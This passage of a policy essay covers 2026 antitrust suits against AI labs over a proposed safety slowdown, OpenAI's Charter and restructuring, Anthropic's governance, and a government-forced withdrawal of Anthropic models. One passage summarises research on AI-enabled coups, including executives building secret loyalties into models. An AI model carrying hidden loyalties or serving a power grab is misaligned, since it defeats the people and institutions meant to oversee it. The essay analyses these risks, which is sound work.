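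Microsoft replied that any injury was indirect and speculative, as Amy Miller (2026) reports in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*. Because the subscribers had bought from OpenAI rather than Microsoft, they would have to show that the clause left OpenAI short of compute, that the shortage limited ChatGPT, and that the limit raised its price. The CMA's findings give some support to the early part of this argument but none to the claim about prices. A large price gap between different labs' models proves little by itself, because buyers do not treat the models as interchangeable.

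In September 2026 the judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. A dismissal at this stage concerns whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, not whether Microsoft held OpenAI back.

### The proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development and put more effort into safety. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. Competitors who discuss such a plan risk an antitrust suit, so he asked the US government to mediate the talks or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

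His rivals Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

Ferguson, by then chairman of the FTC, responded three days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let existing firms stop competing with each other. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

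On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) summarises their argument that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers will therefore get less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption.

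Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request by large AI companies to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. This is much more than permission to talk about safety, and the difference affects nearly every legal question that follows. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. According to Law360, his administration also dismissed the exemption request as an attempt to dig a moat, or a barrier against competitors.

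### Agreement or parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that slows development on its own does not violate it, even if it hopes others will follow. Lawyers call similar but independent decisions parallel conduct. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete in each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the case because each company could have had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and the complaint contained too few facts suggesting an agreement.

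The labs can make a similar argument. Their leaders publicly endorsed a general aim, and the Associated Press mentions no agreed date, limit on training or penalty for not complying. Each lab also has its own reasons to be careful, including the damage an accident would do to its business.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps the subscribers more. A cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The distributors complied. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to each other, because each knew that the plan depended on the others and took part anyway. An open essay that calls on named competitors to slow down, followed by their approval within hours, looks somewhat similar. But the distributors then changed their terms,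 and the subscribers would have a much stronger case if they could show that the labs delayed models after 12 September.

The best safety argument for a joint slowdown creates a further difficulty for the labs. Suppose a three-month delay for safety tests costs a lab $2 billion in lost customers if it waits alone, but very little if all its rivals wait too. Each lab may then want a common delay but refuse to go first. If the labs do all delay, courts could treat that as evidence of an agreement, because they look for conduct that would be against a company's interest unless its competitors did the same.

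The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under the FTC Act, even if no agreement follows. In 2006 it obtained a settlement from Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a conference call with investors to outline a plan for ending a price war. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the Act, and the FTC's invitation-to-collude cases have mainly involved proposals about prices and customers.

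### Safety as a defence

If the labs did agree, the legality of their agreement would depend on its terms. Courts treat some agreements between rivals as automatically illegal, above all those that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Most others fall under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then respond by showing that the agreement benefits competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits.

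A common test for dangerous capabilities would probably fall under the rule of reason, because each lab could still train and sell what it liked. A promise by four rivals to release no stronger models for six months looks more like a limit on output. Even then, a judge might hesitate to condemn it automatically, since courts reserve that treatment for kinds of agreement they know well. One suggestive precedent is a 1969 case in which the Department of Justice accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on the claim, but the government clearly regarded slower innovation as an antitrust injury.

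The labs' natural defence, that the delay would make everyone safer, is weak in court because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that danger, reasoning that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

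The labs would do better to argue that a joint measure improves competition than that unsafe AI could hurt people who never chose to use it. The second argument does not help much, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. The first is stronger because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, for example, and a shared test would let them compare models, which gives each lab a reason to do better. This argument works well for testing and disclosure but badly for a simple promise to wait.

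Competitors may lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals, under a doctrine named after *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961). Amodei and Altman can therefore ask for safety rules or an exemption without breaking antitrust law, whatever Ferguson thinks of their motives. The doctrine would not protect a private agreement to slow development while they wait for an answer. Informal approval from officials would not protect it either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if federal officials had known of their scheme and tacitly accepted it. A waiver that reliably stopped private suits would need an act of Congress.

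### Guidance or an exemption

Companies can get some reassurance without an antitrust waiver. The Department of Justice issues business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge a company's proposed plan, and the FTC gives advisory opinions. In 2000 the department used such a letter to clear a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to share information about cyber threats, which is close to what safety teams at AI labs might want to do. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave the labs more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

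However, a letter covers only the plan described, the department can change its mind, and private plaintiffs can still sue for three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces that risk for joint research projects. It guarantees that courts will judge them under the rule of reason and, if the partners notify the government, limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. The Act would suit a shared programme of safety tests, but it generally excludes promises not to pursue other research.

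In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether the labs needed special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another feared that even ordinary antitrust analysis would tempt agencies to trade off competition against safety, which they lack the expertise to do and which the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, saying the major developers had shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public themselves. Only one or so was open to an exemption. The Chamber published the answers without names or numbers, so they are better evidence of the arguments experts make than of how widely the profession shares them.

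The case for an antitrust exemption is strongest if dangerous capabilities are months away. Korinek and Vipra, who generally want more competition, acknowledge that competition may push labs to cut corners on safety. No single lab can remove that pressure by behaving well, and legislation may take years. Until then, fear of triple damages could discourage even harmless conversations between safety researchers.

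The argument against an antitrust exemption is that it would benefit the current leaders by letting them decide among themselves how fast the frontier moves, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a delay was for safety or commercial reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they also propose a way to hold talks on safety.

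Open-weight models complicate both positions. The best open model trails the frontier by about three months, so if the four defendants paused for longer than that, developers outside the agreement could catch up. Customers could then switch to those developers, which would limit the harm to competition but also make the pause less useful for safety. A lasting slowdown has to bind everyone, including Chinese labs and American companies that are not in the lawsuit. This gives the leaders an honest reason to ask for both regulation and an exemption, a combination Ferguson distrusts.

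The subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay, basing their case on public statements. A judge would only have to find an agreement plausible on the alleged facts to let the case go forward. Proving the agreement would require other evidence, such as private messages between the companies or changes to their training and release schedules.

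## What AI companies have pledged and how they stand towards governments

The subscribers who sued in September 2026 allege that four labs agreed to compete less. OpenAI had already promised, in the Charter it published in April 2018, to stop competing altogether in certain circumstances. It was still a nonprofit research lab at the time, and the Charter set out how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

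### OpenAI's Charter and the fear of a single controller

In its Charter, OpenAI promised not to enable uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It did not say how much concentration would be undue or who would decide. The promise is about uses of AI, so it applies more clearly to a dictator who uses a model for surveillance than to OpenAI's own growth.

OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. It feared a race in which nobody had time for safety precautions. The details would vary, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

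These two commitments can conflict. If the runner-up lets the leader use its researchers and computers, the leader has less reason to hurry, but fewer organizations end up controlling AGI. The only safeguard is that OpenAI must judge the leader to have good values. Antitrust law might also be an obstacle, since a bare agreement between rivals to stop competing closely resembles the output limits that courts treat most harshly.

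OpenAI's founders worried from the start about who would control AGI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, someone other than Google should do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. By 2017 some of the founders were worried about Musk. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for compute, and its leaders agreed to set up a for-profit company. Musk, who was helping fund the lab, wanted a majority stake in the new company, the post of chief executive and initial control. He expected his influence to fall to about 25 per cent as the board grew.

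In September 2017, Musk's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, but saw no sense in building a company that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had argued that they had power over him because they could leave. They replied that a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual. (OpenAI staff did succeed with a threat of mass resignation in November 2023, but they used it to bring back a chief executive rather than restrain one.) Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after their email.

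OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit and chose which messages to include, though some are unflattering. In July 2017 Sutskever listed "an overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed, and he hoped for exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. So although the founders objected to one person controlling AGI, at least some of them were willing to see one lab get far ahead by denying rivals an important input.

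### Who can enforce the Charter

When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it required every investor and employee to sign an agreement that the new company's duty to the Charter came before their own returns (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could hold it to that duty, but members of the public could not, even though the mission is meant to benefit them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

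Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's founding mission, but a jury in Oakland deliberated for two hours and rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed that mission. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals for this kind of enforcement. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

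The attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation must publish OpenAI's Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. A San Francisco court settles any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contains a similar condition.

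OpenAI would therefore find it hard to drop the Charter unnoticed. But *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain, points out that the promise to stop and assist is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company. The Foundation must also warn California 21 days before it consents to certain changes, including a new mission or a change of control, but rewriting the Charter is not one of them.

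On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model. On other questions, the directors can also consider profit. A lab might well accumulate power through lobbying, exclusive contracts and sales to governments, which are not obviously safety questions. OpenAI's pledge against concentrating power is therefore weaker than its safety commitments, even though both come from the same document.

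According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page from October 2026, all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they mostly supervise themselves. One of the two exceptions, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board within twelve months. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares after the restructuring and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. If the Foundation opposed a removal, the remaining shareholders could succeed only with Microsoft's help.

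### The end of the profit cap

Until 2025 OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The restructuring replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did now that there were many strong AGI companies.

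The market figures support Altman's description of the present, since several labs are close together, but they support his conclusion much less well. In a competitive market few investors would ever earn a hundredfold return, so the original cap would cost them almost nothing. The cap would matter if one lab came to dominate, which Korinek and Vipra still consider possible, because it would then act as insurance for the public. OpenAI did expect to set lower caps for later investors, which might have put off people whose money it needed, but that is a reason to raise the caps rather than abolish them.

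The Foundation's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the deal. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Before the deal, according to a report cited in Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit owned only about 2 per cent, plus everything above the profit caps. The new terms leave the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company. If OpenAI captures a large part of the economy, the Foundation gets 26 cents of each extra dollar instead of the whole dollar above the caps, unless the warrant makes up the difference. OpenAI has not disclosed the warrant's size. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which used to exclude AGI, now include it.

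### New principles in 2026

In April, Altman (2026) promised in *Our principles* to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". He wants democratic processes, not just labs, to decide the most important questions about AI. The document leaves out OpenAI's earlier promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems before going further.

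The Charter still formally stands. OpenAI had it on its website in June 2026, and its agreements with the attorneys general still refer to it, although Euronews (2026) compared the two texts as an old version and a new one. But OpenAI's chief executive now explains the company's principles without the Charter's most demanding promise. In late 2025, Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to publish how it would carry out that promise, including how it would judge that a rival was close enough to AGI.

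Altman mainly proposes to counter concentrated power by giving as many people as possible access to AI. Access makes users more capable but does not give them control over the model. A ChatGPT subscriber cannot change the model's rules or stop OpenAI from withdrawing it. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, however, can keep using it whatever the developer decides.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

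Anthropic relies more on voting rules. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which five trustees hold a special class of stock and manage it for a stated purpose rather than for private benefit. The trust would elect one of the company's five directors at first and three later.

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 confirms that the trust elects a majority of the board and that trustees may not directly own the company's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The seven co-founders hold that share through a joint company, so the other shareholders combined cannot outvote them.

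Without supervoting shares, Anthropic's founders would have limited voting power because their stakes are roughly equal and fairly modest, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. The pledges weaken their motive to put profit first, but also mean they would bear less of the loss from a bad decision. Their control ends once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

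Both designs protect a lab's leaders from investors who want quick returns. Anthropic's design separates overseers from owners more clearly than OpenAI's overlapping boards do, and a board majority chosen by the trust could in principle dismiss a chief executive whom the founders support. But the trust's powers can be amended, so its independence depends on who must consent to an amendment. Fortune (June 2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. The article was about a paper that still rated Anthropic's design above OpenAI's.

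Protection from investors does little to stop a company's leaders from gaining too much power, and it removes one group that could have restrained them. Sutskever and Brockman judged Musk's terms by what he could do with control, regardless of what he said he intended. By that standard, control by seven people is better than control by one, but seven is still a very small group. Anthropic also has no nonprofit parent for state attorneys general to supervise.

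### From market power to political power

Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI becomes able to do most kinds of work, concentration in the AI market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power and influence. A company that dominated general-purpose AI would supply an input to businesses, newspapers, ministries and armies, and could favour some of them over others.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei counts AI companies, his own industry, among those who might gain excessive power, though he worries more about some governments. He notes that labs run large data centres, know best how to use their models and reach enormous numbers of people every day, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

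*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might use AI to seize power without the soldiers and officials it would need today. Those people may refuse to take part, and that check would disappear if AI systems could do their work. The danger grows if systems obey one leader, if someone has built hidden loyalties into them, or if only a few people can use the strongest capabilities for tasks such as hacking and planning. For example, a lab's executives could build secret loyalties into models that an army later adopts.

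A lab could rival a state in this way only if its lead lasted long enough to use, it controlled what its models do, and the government could not respond in time. Current evidence for a lasting lead is weak, because the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public one. But labs may have stronger private models, and the intelligence feedback loop could make even a short lead decisive.

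A lab's control over how its AI is used is also incomplete. Google and Amazon, for instance, could cut off most of Anthropic's compute. A lab that owned its chips, data centres and distribution would not face that check, so vertical integration matters politically as well as commercially. Google comes closest to owning all three. Employees could also refuse to cooperate, but that would be a smaller obstacle once AI does most of a lab's research.

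Comparing a company's market value with a country's yearly output is a poor way to judge whether the company could rival a government. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is close to Spain's gross domestic product (GDP). But GDP measures what a country produces in one year, while market value reflects the profits investors expect over all future years.

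In the simplest formula, a company's value equals next year's profit divided by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the expected growth rate of profits. If r is 8 per cent and g is 4 per cent, a company with $70 billion of profit is worth $1.75 trillion. A country's yearly income of $1.75 trillion, valued the same way, would be worth nearly $44 trillion.

Revenue is not comparable with GDP either, because GDP counts only the value each firm adds. A lab with $50 billion in revenue that pays $35 billion to cloud companies and other suppliers adds $15 billion to GDP. A company also cannot spend its market value. Anthropic's base offering sold about $81 billion of stock, less than 5 per cent of its first-day market value. A government can tax its whole economy every year, and it has courts and police to make people comply.

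### The shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act against a leading lab. Early that month President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. A company that cannot check every user's nationality would have to switch the model off for everyone to comply with such a ban.

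According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government's decision was apparently triggered by a report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safety restrictions) from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Given the government's poor relations with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

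The legal basis was doubtful too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog disputes the theory that letting foreigners use the model amounted to exporting technology, arguing that the outputs do not exist until someone asks for them and that the department itself does not count potential access as an export. Officials might have put the model's parameters on the list of controlled items instead, but the Trump administration had withdrawn the rule that would have created a category for them. Just Security adds that a compulsory licensing system would need a statute and that courts would quickly block a system that lacked one.

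A lab may obey an order it could defeat in court, because a lawsuit can last longer than a model's commercial life. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group vetted by the government, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. In August the administration reportedly finished its framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reaches much the same view.

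These events are strong evidence that the US government still has power over the labs. Governments elsewhere are in a weaker position. Their citizens and companies lost access to Anthropic's models because of a decision in Washington, and those governments had no say in it.

A government that commands the labs could also concentrate power itself. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that officials will inevitably turn a regulatory choke point into a political tool, even if it was created with good intentions. It prefers the voluntary testing that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the Commerce Department since 2024. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state as well as lab executives, because a president with exclusive access to the best models would already have the legitimacy that a company lacks. In July 2017 Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, sketched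 a path for the organization from nonprofit to for-profit company to "government project", with the date left open.

Secret rules could also weaken competition. If officials can delay a release at their discretion, a lab with political connections has an advantage over a newcomer without them. A full 30-day delay would use up about a third of the current lead over open-weight models. Public criteria and a right of appeal would leave less room for favouritism, though the criteria would have to be well chosen. Tech Policy Press warns that a threshold based on training compute would miss capabilities that developers add later with little extra compute.

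The June order worked against a company that sold its models openly and obeyed the law. A ban on sales does not by itself stop a lab from using a model internally, which is where the coup scenarios begin. Officials who depended on the lab's models for their own work might also hesitate to act. The labs' pledges have been tested even less. OpenAI dropped its profit cap before it had limited anyone's windfall, and no lab has yet had to choose between using a dominant position and keeping a promise not to.
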